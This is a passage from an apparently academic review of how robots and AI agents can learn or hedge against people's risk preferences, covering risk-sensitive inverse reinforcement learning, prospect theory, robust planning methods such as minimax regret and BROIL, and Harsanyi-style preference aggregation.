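The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap between the cars more accurately than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants, with errors 10.6% lower on average. Its errors were 22% lower for a highly risk-averse driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, and 13 to 14% lower for a driver whom Singh and colleagues describe as averse to ambiguity. The two models gave virtually the same results for a risk-neutral driver, who stayed about three lengths back. For the most cautious driver, the risk-sensitive model did worse on a few segments when the cars were far apart. When they were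 close and a collision was possible, it correctly predicted braking, with a probability of 89%, while the risk-neutral model rated moving even closer as more likely.

The inferred sets may explain why the drivers behaved differently. The cautious driver acted as if the leader's chance of braking was between 50% and 85%, far above the true 30%, and as if the leader hardly ever accelerated. The risk-neutral driver's set was small and was not skewed towards any manoeuvre.

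The ambiguity-averse driver's set allowed a wide range of probabilities for acceleration and gave braking a very low probability. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds, and the standard illustration is a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the known urn whether red or black wins the prize. No single estimate of the unknown mix can justify both choices, but a person who considers a range of mixes and prepares for the least favourable will make them. Singh and colleagues say that this kind of uncertainty led the driver to brake early. But it isn't obvious why doubts about acceleration should make anyone brake, so the set may describe the driving better than it describes the driver's beliefs.

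The cautious driver's set raises a similar doubt. It leaves out the true probability of 30%, so this driver may simply have overestimated how often the leader braked. A risk-neutral model with its own estimate of the odds might have captured some of the same improvement, but Singh and colleagues did not test one. They do show that the cost weights alone could not explain this driver's behavior. The two models gave mostly similar weights, although the weight on getting too close nearly doubled, from 0.05 to 0.09.

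A minute of driving can also leave the set too wide, because many manoeuvres add no new information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the robot is often the main source of surprises for the person beside it, so it can choose informative ones. Their method favours events likely to test a part of the boundary that earlier choices did not. In their experiments the estimates settled faster and varied less from run to run.

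### Cumulative prospect theory

Another approach borrows a ready-made description of human choice from behavioural economics. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, alters both the values of outcomes and their probabilities. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now or expected to get. The value function is

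$$v(x)=x^{\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain of } x,\qquad v(-x)=-\lambda\,x^{\beta}\ \text{ for a loss of } x$$

When α and β are below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. λ measures loss aversion, and when it is above 1, a loss counts for more than an equal gain. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates (α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25), losing $100 counts for as much as winning about $251.

The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight:

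$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Losses have the same formula with a different exponent, δ. Exponents below 1 make small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory ranks them from best to worst and gives the i-th the weight

$$\pi_i=w(p_1+\dots+p_i)-w(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1})$$

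It treats losses in the same way, starting with the worst. This use of running totals is what makes the theory "cumulative".

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked whether the theory would help robots predict people. They recruited 30 Americans online and had them imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for a late return. The light had either a 5% or a 95% chance of turning red. Participants received the exact probability, no probability, or a record of earlier cars (for instance, 19 red lights for 380 cars). They answered once within eight seconds and once without a time limit.

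Most people chose to stop in every condition, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating had the lower expected cost. Suppose the late fine is $35 and the light has a 5% chance of turning red. Accelerating then costs 0.05 × 500 = $25 on average, so a risk-neutral driver accelerates. But with Tversky and Kahneman's δ of 0.69, the 5% gets a weight of about 11%. The felt cost of accelerating is then 0.11 × 500^0.88, or about 26, while that of stopping is 35^0.88, or about 23. Loss aversion doesn't affect the comparison because λ multiplies both sides.

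The standard model of noisy choice cannot predict that a majority will stop, because it always gives the option with the better average a probability of at least one half. Kwon and colleagues found that prospect theory predicted the participants' choices more accurately. In a second experiment, people stacked cups alongside a robot arm. When the arm used prospect theory, it predicted that they would prefer safer but less rewarding moves, and it kept out of their way. Teams with this arm finished the task more efficiently, and participants preferred working with it.

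To avoid collisions, a robot should predict people's mistakes as well as their wishes. A proxy agent, which acts on a person's behalf, should copy her attitude to risk but not her mistakes about probabilities. Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choices suboptimal, and a driver who treats a 5% chance as 11% may be making an error that she would not want her car to repeat. She may still want the car to act on her dislike of losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that an attitude to risk can be hard to tell apart from a mistake about probabilities.

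The reference point is also unknown. A 15-minute ride is a gain for a passenger who expected 20 minutes and a loss for one who expected 10. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) builds gains, losses and a reference point into inverse reinforcement learning, and applies the method to passengers deciding whether to accept a fare as prices change. The method fits only a few numbers, each with a clear meaning, but the designer has to choose the form of the value function in advance. Singh and colleagues avoid that choice by learning the set of probabilities directly.

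### Guessing from a description

A software agent may have no driving to observe, but it often knows something about its user. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small language models short biographies of 400 invented people and asked for each person's attitude to risk as an investor. One model classed 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk averse, and the other classed 90% and 16%. Studies of real people also find women more cautious on average. But when the models chose between gambles on behalf of these invented people, the prospect-theory parameters fitted to their choices barely differed between men and women or between age groups.

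The people were invented, so the experiment cannot show whether any individual guess was right. An assistant that relied on such guesses would probably book B for Kate because she is a woman. Liu and colleagues propose further training to make a model's answers fit each biography, but they take the training labels from the same kind of guess. The training could make the answers more consistent without bringing them closer to what any real person wants.

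### How a learned profile changes a plan

In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) simulate a care-centre robot that uses a patient's profile to plan how it delivers medicine and prepares meals. The robot scores plans on time, safety, battery use, closeness to the patient and manner of approach, and weights the scores by what it has learned about the patient. For a patient who prioritises speed, the weights are 0.50 for time and 0.12 for safety, while for one who puts safety first they are 0.10 for time and 0.50 for safety.

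Suppose a short route through a busy corridor scores 0.4 for time and 0.6 for danger, and a longer, quieter route scores 0.7 for time and 0.3 for danger, with lower scores better. Ignoring the other features, the speed-oriented patient's weighted total is 0.50 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.27 for the short route and 0.39 for the longer one, so the robot takes the short route. The safety-first patient's totals are 0.34 and 0.22, so the robot takes the longer route.

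The simulated robot behaved in much the same way. It tended to take shorter routes for speed-oriented patients, even through riskier corridors, and to make them quick meals such as sandwiches. For safety-first patients, it accepted longer routes and tended to approach the bed from the safer side, even when the patient preferred the other. The robot started with equal weights and used the patient's ratings to correct them after each task. Kungurtsev and colleagues ran five simulations of 40 tasks each for each of five types of patient, and the robot identified the patient's main concern in all 25. It typically came close to the true weights after one task for the speed-oriented patient and nine for the safety-first patient, but needed 29 for a patient who cared most about saving energy.

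These patients were simulated with formulas that turned the true weights into ratings with a little noise, and real patients are unlikely to be so consistent. The robot also treats safety as just another preference, adding up a route's danger the same way it adds up its length. It therefore learns how much a patient dislikes danger, but not whether the patient would accept a worse average result to avoid a rare disaster. The planner would also need a risk metric or a learned set of probabilities to represent that trade-off.

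### Do people want a machine that acts like them?

Learning from a person's driving makes sense only if the person wants to be driven that way. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this in a driving simulator and found that people tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they believed was their own, but they drove more aggressively than they thought. Their preferences also depended on the traffic situation.

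A later survey by researchers at Florida Atlantic University had a similar result. They asked 352 volunteers about their own speed, lane changes, following distance and overtaking, and what they would want from a self-driving car. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports that the results support designing cars to behave like a less aggressive version of a human driver. However, the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues found unreliable. Research on cars' apparent personalities also suggests that people do not simply want a copy of themselves. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that riders felt safer in a car that seemed agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, but that how extroverted or open it seemed made no difference.

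Supporters of the first view can reply that these findings count against copying a person's behaviour, which a proxy agent does not have to do. It needs to estimate how much risk the person accepts from a machine, and the person's driving is only one source of evidence. Someone who follows other cars closely may trust her own reflexes more than a computer's, or may be late for work. A car could instead ask which of two rides she preferred, or learn from ratings as the care robot does.

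This reply preserves the aim of learning each person's attitude to risk but weakens the case for inferring it from their driving, the most convenient source of data. The minute of driving that Singh and colleagues collected from each person can predict how that person will drive but may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. The value of learning individual attitudes depends on how much passengers differ in the caution they want from a car. If they differ little, a single cautious setting would serve nearly everyone as well as a learned one.

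## Second view: choose a plan that holds up whatever the person wants

A car that picks up a passenger for the first time has no driving record or ratings from that passenger to learn from. According to the second view, it can still plan sensibly by considering every reward function the passenger might plausibly have and choosing a plan that does acceptably under all of them. The designer needs to know only the range of preferences across passengers.

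### One passenger, two possibilities

Suppose the passenger is either a hurried user or a cautious one, and the car assigns each a probability of 50%. The table shows how much each user values three plans, given their tolerance for the ride's risks.

| Plan | Hurried user | Cautious user | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | −2 | 9 | −2 | 8 |
| Middle | 13 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 | 7 |
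| Slow | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 15 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the person's true preferences. The slow plan has a regret of 15 for a hurried user, who gets 5 from it but would have got 20 from the fast plan.

A planner that maximises the average picks the fast plan. Maximin picks the slow plan, which has the best worst case. Minimax regret picks the middle plan, which has the smallest maximum regret. Neither user would choose that plan for themselves, but it limits the loss from guessing wrong about who is in the car.

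The car can do even better by choosing between plans at random. If it takes the slow plan 90% of the time and the middle plan 10%, either user gets 5.8 on average, compared with a worst case of 5 for the slow plan alone. If it takes the fast plan with probability 5/13 and the middle plan otherwise, the largest average regret falls from 7 to about 4.3. But these figures are averages over the car's random choice. With the second mix, a cautious passenger would have a 38% chance of a ride she values at −2, and she may dislike that gamble as much as Kate dislikes gambling on a table.

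### Maximin and minimax regret

Let V(π, R) be the average total reward of policy π when R is the true reward function, and let 𝓡 be the set of reward functions that fit what the system knows. Maximin solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ V(\pi,R)$$

and minimax regret solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',R)-V(\pi,R)\Big]$$

where π′ is the rival policy that would have been best under R. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because maximin leads to conservative policies. Maximin can reject a plan for doing badly under some reward function even if every other plan would do just as badly. Regret counts against a plan only what a rival would have gained.

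Maximin also depends on where zero falls on each user's scale. Suppose the cautious user is on her way to a party and values every plan 10 points more, at 8, 14 and 16. The gaps between her values stay the same, but the worst cases become 8, 13 and 5, so maximin switches from the slow plan to the middle one. The regrets do not change, but minimax regret depends on the units of each user's scale. If the cautious user's original values were half as large, the fast plan's largest regret would fall to 4 and minimax regret would choose it. Her choices between plans would be the same on either scale, so they cannot show which scale is right.

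Regret has a practical advantage over maximin when the system can ask questions. The middle plan's largest regret is 7, which occurs if the passenger is hurried and would have preferred the fast plan. The system can therefore ask whether the passenger is hurried, and no answer could reveal a plan more than 7 points better. The slow plan's worst case of 5 doesn't show whether asking would help, because it would be 5 even if a hurried passenger had no better option. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) makes the same point about maximin in general.

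The method from 2009 keeps a lower and an upper limit on each unknown reward. Each question asks whether a reward is at least the midpoint of its limits, so either answer halves the gap between them. To choose a reward to ask about, the method multiplies each gap by how often the current plan, or the rival plan that causes the largest regret, would collect that reward. It picks the largest product, since learning about a reward that neither plan collects cannot reduce the regret. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, Regan and Boutilier found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 68% of the original uncertainty still unresolved. In a problem of sharing computing resources between servers, the method asked about only 12% of 900 rewards, whereas a version based on maximin asked about 68%. A program supplied the answers, so these tests do not show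 how well people would handle such questions.

Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin, because each candidate policy must be compared, under every possible reward function, with the best policy for that function. Regan and Boutilier reduce the work by listing the policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function and comparing candidates only with those. The length of the list depends mainly on how many separate things the reward function measures. In problems with 64 states, raising the number of unknown reward values from 2 to 8 increased the average length of the list from about 2 policies to about 6,100, and the time to compile it from one second to more than 21 hours.

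### Inverse Reward Design

Often the only evidence for constructing the set of possible reward functions is one function that a designer has written down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat that function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. A designer usually checks that the reward works in the particular situations they have in mind, so what it implies in other situations may be unintended.

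In one example, a robot's designer expects dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never thought of, and drives through it because the reward function has no penalty for doing so.

As in inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. The method gives each candidate set of weights c the probability

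$$P(c\mid\tilde c)\ \propto\ P(c)\,\frac{e^{\,k\,c\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(c)}$$

Here c̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ contains the average feature totals of the behaviour those weights produce in the environment she had in mind. P(c) is the probability of c before seeing the written reward, and k measures how good she is at writing rewards. Z(c) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written. A candidate c is therefore likely if the behaviour produced by the written reward scores well under c, compared with the behaviour the other rewards would have produced.

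There is no lava in the environment she had in mind, so the lava total is zero whatever reward function she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the exponential and out of Z, and the robot learns nothing about it. If the robot started with equal probabilities for rewards of −1, 0 and +1 per square of lava, it still has them after reading the reward function. Crossing three squares of lava then adds 0 to a route's reward on average, but −3 in the worst case. Maximising the average over the candidates is the same as planning for a single average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the method with worst-case planning.

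They tested the idea on small simulated maps. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot using the new method reliably avoided it when it had a separate indicator for each type of ground, and largely avoided it when it had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot failed because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The new method faced a harder inference because the labels were not a weighted sum of the sensor readings. It had to find weights on the readings that matched the designer's intended behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

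Worst-case planning also needed two choices that the theory does not settle. The first is whether to pick a single worst reward function for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Picking one for each step is more pessimistic, but it worked better in the tests, probably because the robot had only a sample of candidates and no single one was bad for every type of ground. The second is where to set the zero point for each candidate, which was also the difficulty with the passenger on her way to a party. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points and got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour on the designer's map. They suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the designer's.

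The method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Weighing the average against the tail

Worst-case planning over a sample of reward functions ignores their probabilities. A candidate with a probability of 1% can decide the plan as easily as one with 90%. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the probabilities. Their method, BROIL, starts with a posterior, which is the probability of each candidate reward function after seeing evidence about the person. It then maximises

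$$w\,\mathbb{E}[V(\pi,R)]+(1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[V(\pi,R)]$$

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, and CVaR is the average of V over the worst fraction q of reward functions. (V is a reward, so low values are bad.) With w = 1 the planner maximises the average, and with w = 0 it considers only the tail.

For the three plans, let q be one half. Each user has a probability of one half, so the worse half is simply the user who does worse. The scores are

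- fast: 9w − 2(1 − w) = 11w − 2
- middle: 8.5w + 4(1 − w) = 4.5w + 4
- slow: 5.5w + 5(1 − w) = 0.5w + 5

The slow plan has the highest score when w is below 0.25, the middle plan from there up to about 0.92, and the fast plan above that. If the car may choose between plans at random, the mixture of 90% slow and 10% middle scores 5.8 at every weight and is the best choice up to w = 0.4. The fast plan still becomes best at about 0.92.

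A real system has far too many policies to list in a table. Brown and colleagues get round this by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the system takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ of a visit and γ is slightly below 1. The value of the policy under candidate Rᵢ is then a plain weighted sum:

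$$V_i=\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)$$

The frequencies cannot be just any numbers. The visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there, p₀(s), plus the discounted arrivals from other states:

$$\sum_a u(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

The tail average has the same form as the CVaR formula for costs, with the signs reversed. If pᵢ is the probability of candidate Rᵢ, the full problem is to choose u, a threshold σ and shortfalls zᵢ that maximise

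$$w\sum_i p_iV_i+(1-w)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{q}\sum_i p_iz_i\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad z_i\ge\sigma-V_i,\ \ z_i\ge 0,\ \ u\ge 0$$

The objective and constraints contain only sums of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The best policy takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the sum of u over all actions in that state. Brown and colleagues solved a problem with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

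### What hedging achieved in tests

In the first of two experiments, Brown and colleagues simulated a factory that must decide when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but had a small chance of a very high cost, which grew with the machine's age. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and took the worst 1% as the tail. The planner never replaced anything with w = 1, while with w = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the two preceding age stages. Intermediate values of w greatly improved performance in the tail with only a small loss in average performance.

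In the second experiment, a robot saw one demonstration that crossed only white squares and had to work out how to treat red ones. The tail was the worst 5% of 2,000 candidates. With w = 0, the planner took a shortcut through a red square, because some candidates penalized white squares nearly as much as red ones, which made a long detour risky too. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing V with the difference in value between the plan and the demonstration. The robot then avoided red completely at w = 0, because the demonstrator had never stepped on it.

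The baseline can matter more than the weight. Suppose the car has watched its passenger take the slow plan. Compared with that plan, the fast plan gains 15 for a hurried user and loses 8 for a cautious one, while the middle plan gains 8 for the first and loses 2 for the second. The car stays with the slow plan until the weight w reaches 0.4. If it has watched her take the fast plan, it chooses the fast plan at every weight, because both alternatives are worse on average and in the tail.

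Both versions of BROIL beat a maximin method and a risk-neutral one in the second experiment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, not on a true reward function.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested the successor method on known rewards in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The method handles continuous movement and does not need the transition probabilities. It runs the current policy, scores the results under every candidate reward function, and adjusts the policy, giving extra influence to the candidates under which the policy did worst. With w = 0.5 and the worse half as the tail, if a car were using the fast plan, the method would give the cautious user's reward function 75% of the influence instead of 50%.

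In three of their tests, the system learned from a few comparisons between demonstrations. The table compares it with a planner that maximises the average over a posterior learned in the same way.

| Task | Measure | Average only | Hedged | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| | Steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 | |
| Reaching with a robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 | 0.15 |
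| | Steps in uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 | |
| Atari boxing game | Hits scored minus hits taken | 1.6 | 23.9 | 0.3 |

Hedging improved ordinary performance as well as safety. In the rubbish task, three comparisons were too few to show whether the demonstrator valued collecting rubbish or just staying in the white area where it lay. The average reward function gave the two about equal weight, so the robot could score well by staying in the white area. Some candidate reward functions penalised being there, so to do well under those too, the robot had to collect rubbish. The results for the arm are less clear, because the number of steps at the target varied widely between runs.

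Maximum caution did not always give the safest plan. In a navigation task, crossing a patch of unknown ground gained 5 points on average but had a 5% chance of losing 500. The robot crossed it when w, the weight on average performance, was high, and almost entirely avoided it when w was low. But the policy trained with w = 0 did worse than the one with w = 0.2, both on average and in the worst outcomes, because training on the worst outcomes alone was unstable.

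### Keeping several plans open

A system can also hedge by postponing part of the choice. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) describes a person's preferences by a range of weights for each objective. In its example, a rescue robot has to keep its route short and stay away from fires. The weight on distance is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the weight on fires is between 0.5 and 0.9. Since the weights must add up to 1, the weight on distance can only be between 0.2 and 0.5.

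One route has an expected length of 6.66 blocks and passes 1.12 fire zones on average, while another takes 8.89 blocks and passes none. The second is better if the weight on distance is below about a third, and the first is better above that. Instead of choosing one route, the method gives the robot a set of permitted actions at each junction. Any combination of these actions keeps the expected distance and number of fire zones within the limits set by the two routes. If the fire spreads and blocks a street, the robot can switch to another permitted action without planning again. But the limits do not guarantee the best route for the person's true weights, so someone who gives distance a weight of 0.2 may still get the first route.

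The method finds the largest such set with an integer program, which is harder to solve than a linear program because some unknowns must be 0 or 1. It solved a drone problem with 113,901 states in under a minute but failed to solve a team-planning problem with 12,475 states within an hour. In an online study, Chen, Boggess and colleagues also asked each of 100 people about their preferences in four ways and used the spread of the answers as the range. Participants preferred a plan based on their preferences to an arbitrary one 63% of the time. They found the set of plans more informative than a single plan 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but showed no clear preference for it overall.

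### Caution that fades with learning

A hedging planner should become less cautious as it learns about the passenger. BROIL does this automatically, whereas maximin does it only after ruling a candidate out completely. Suppose the car becomes 75% sure that its passenger is hurried. The worse half of cases for the fast plan then consists of the 25% in which she is cautious and another 25% in which she is hurried, so the plan's tail average rises from −2 to 9. This exceeds the middle plan's 8.5, so the car takes the fast plan even with w = 0.

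Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, link caution to learning more directly. Their system is uncertain about its environment, not about anyone's preferences, but the idea could apply to both. It assigns a probability bᵢ to each type of environment it might be in and measures its overall uncertainty by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i b_i\ln b_i$$

which is zero when the system is certain and highest when all types are equally likely. The planner then prepares for the least favourable odds within a distance of its best estimate, and that distance is proportional to H. Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the resulting value is never below that of a planner whose caution never fades.

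In their worked example, the system can sprint or crawl across a bridge. The reward for reaching the other side is 100, and the penalties are 1 for sprinting, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting succeeds only in benign conditions. The system crawls until it is 98.3% sure that conditions are benign, and then sprints.

The example does not show that the extra caution helps. If p is the probability of benign conditions, sprinting is worth 100p − 1,000(1 − p) − 1 = 1,100p − 1,001 on average, and crawling is worth 80. The two are equal at p = 1,081/1,100, or 98.3%, so a planner that simply maximises the average switches at the same point as the cautious method. Near that point, the extra caution lowers both values equally and cancels out, and Ganguly and Křetínský note that its strength does not affect the threshold. The extra caution can also be misplaced,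 since at even odds the method assigns crawling a value of −682 even though crawling is safe in both types of environment.

### Who sets the weight?

Brown and colleagues describe w as reflecting the user's tolerance for risk, but in their examples it depends on the task. A car that sees a strange object in the road should be cautious, while a vacuum cleaner that sees a strange pattern on the floor can carry on. Javed and colleagues reported tests with a weight of 0.8, 0.15 or 0.3, depending on the task. For rubbish collection and boxing, they reported the weight that gave the best results. Nobody could choose a weight that way for a real passenger, because measuring the results requires knowing what she wants.

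The weight w also doesn't measure Kate's attitude to risk in the usual sense. V already averages over everything that might happen in the world, so the tail contains only unfavourable reward functions, not accidents or bad luck. If an assistant knew Kate's tastes exactly, only one reward function would be left. The average and the tail would then be the same, and BROIL would send her to Restaurant A for every value of w.

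Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, keep the two attitudes apart. A person of type θ judges the uncertain cost C with her own risk metric, and the machine applies a second metric to its uncertainty about her type:

$$\rho^{\text{machine}}\big(\rho_\theta^{\text{person}}(C)\big)$$

The inner metric represents Kate's reluctance to gamble on a table, and the outer metric represents how averse the assistant is to the risk of misjudging Kate. If the outer metric is the mean, the assistant serves the average type of person, and if it is a value at risk, the assistant aims to serve a chosen share of types well. Capponi and colleagues give the example of an investment firm whose software manages clients' money. The client has an attitude to market losses, and the firm has its own attitude to misjudging the client, which could damage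 its reputation.

The passenger suffers most when the car misreads her, so she has a good claim to set the outer metric too. But a weight like 0.6 would mean little to her, and its effect depends on the candidates and the scale the designer chose for their rewards, so it may be better to show her the plans. Xu and Mannor showed how to compute every efficient trade-off between expected and worst-case performance when rewards are uncertain. In the three-plan example, moving from fast to middle lowers the average by 0.5 and raises the worst case by 6, while moving from middle to slow lowers the average by another 3 and raises the worst case by only 1. Most people could choose from that list without settling on a weight, and every weight between 0.25 and 0.92 leads to the middle plan.

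### When the true preference is not on the list

Suppose the middle plan uses a winding road and the passenger gets carsick, which the designer never considered. She values the fast plan at 6, the middle plan at −10 and the slow plan at 8. Minimax regret still selects the middle plan, because the largest possible regret is 7 for the two users on the list, but this passenger is not on the list and her regret is 18.

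More evidence may not reveal the mistake. A system that can choose only between "hurried" and "cautious" will grow more confident in whichever fits her behaviour better and treat the rest as random error. It will then become less cautious while it is still wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method cannot be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation of the true one. For instance, if their robot saw the ground only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wanted.

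One remedy is to add more candidates, but a worst-case rule can then change its choice because of a single unlikely one. With the carsick passenger on the list, the largest regrets are 8 for the fast plan, 18 for the middle plan and 15 for the slow plan, so minimax regret switches to the fast plan for everyone, however rare carsickness is. BROIL is steadier because it accounts for how likely each candidate is. If carsick passengers have a probability of 2% and the other two types 49% each, it still chooses the middle plan for weights between about 0.38 and 0.87. This limits the influence of far-fetched candidates, but it also gives the carsick passenger little protection.

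## Third view: combine everyone's preferences into one policy

A carmaker that ships one driving style to all its customers cannot adapt it to each rider, and a company whose chatbot uses the same model for everyone has a similar problem. Even if such a company knows quite well how its customers differ, it needs a rule for combining their preferences. Supporters of the third view want that rule to be explicit, so that people can inspect it and object to it.

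Suppose 40% of a robotaxi company's passengers are hurried and 60% are cautious, and they value the three plans as before.

| Plan | Hurried (40%) | Cautious (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | −2 | 6.8 |
| Middle | 13 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Slow | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |

The middle plan has the highest average score, but the slow plan wins a vote because 60% of passengers rank it first. A vote doesn't measure how strongly passengers prefer one plan to another. Switching from the middle plan to the slow one lowers each hurried passenger's score by 8 points and raises each cautious passenger's by only 2.

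### Harsanyi's theorem

The classic argument for maximising an average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three assumptions:

1. Every person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The planner acting for them also ranks gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities.
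3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$U=\sum_i w_i\,u_i+b$$

By the third assumption, the planner's score for a gamble can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles. By the second assumption, the planner's score is also the average of its scores for the two gambles. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant. The weights are positive if the planner must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

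The theorem does not determine the weights. A person's choices among gambles do not fix the zero or the unit of her utility scale, so "equal weights" means nothing without a common scale. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, discusses a deeper objection by Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who argue that these utilities describe choices among gambles and that Harsanyi never connected them to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of certain outcomes. If that ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem's sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

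The first assumption fails for people like Kate, who will not gamble on getting a table. If everyone were like her, a planner that added up expected utilities would send them all to Restaurant A, though each would rather book B. The planner could instead add up each gamble's value to each person, adjusted for their attitude to risk, as the table above does. But it would then not be maximising expected utility, so the theorem would not justify adding these values.

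### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's planner uses one set of probabilities, but the joint owners of a robot may expect different things to happen. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked which policies are Pareto optimal for them, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for another. Each owner judges the policies by their own beliefs. Critch proved that the robot must choose the action a that maximises

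$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\;\mathbb{E}_j[U_j\mid o,a]$$

Here o is everything the robot has observed so far, and P_j(o) is the probability owner j assigned to those observations. E_j is an average under owner j's beliefs. Each owner's wishes therefore gain or lose weight depending on how well that owner predicted the robot's observations.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With fixed, roughly equal weights, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. But both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, since each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The formula produces this policy. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, Alice's weight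 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, nine times Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

If the owners share the same beliefs, their weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum. Otherwise, even a small advantage in prediction soon shifts most of the weight to the owner who predicts better. If Alice assigns 60% probability to each day's actual outcome and Bob assigns it 40%, her share of the weight rises from 50% to 98% in ten days.

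This is a doubtful basis for a public service. Whatever the cake's colour, Alice and Bob get a total of 30 instead of the 40 they would get by sharing. They agree to the bet only because their forecasts conflict. It would also be hard to explain to a passenger that her comfort counts for less because someone else was better at predicting traffic. Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and notes that they may have reasons to misreport them. Critch also points out that Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves only one owner can satisfy it.

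### What rankings leave out

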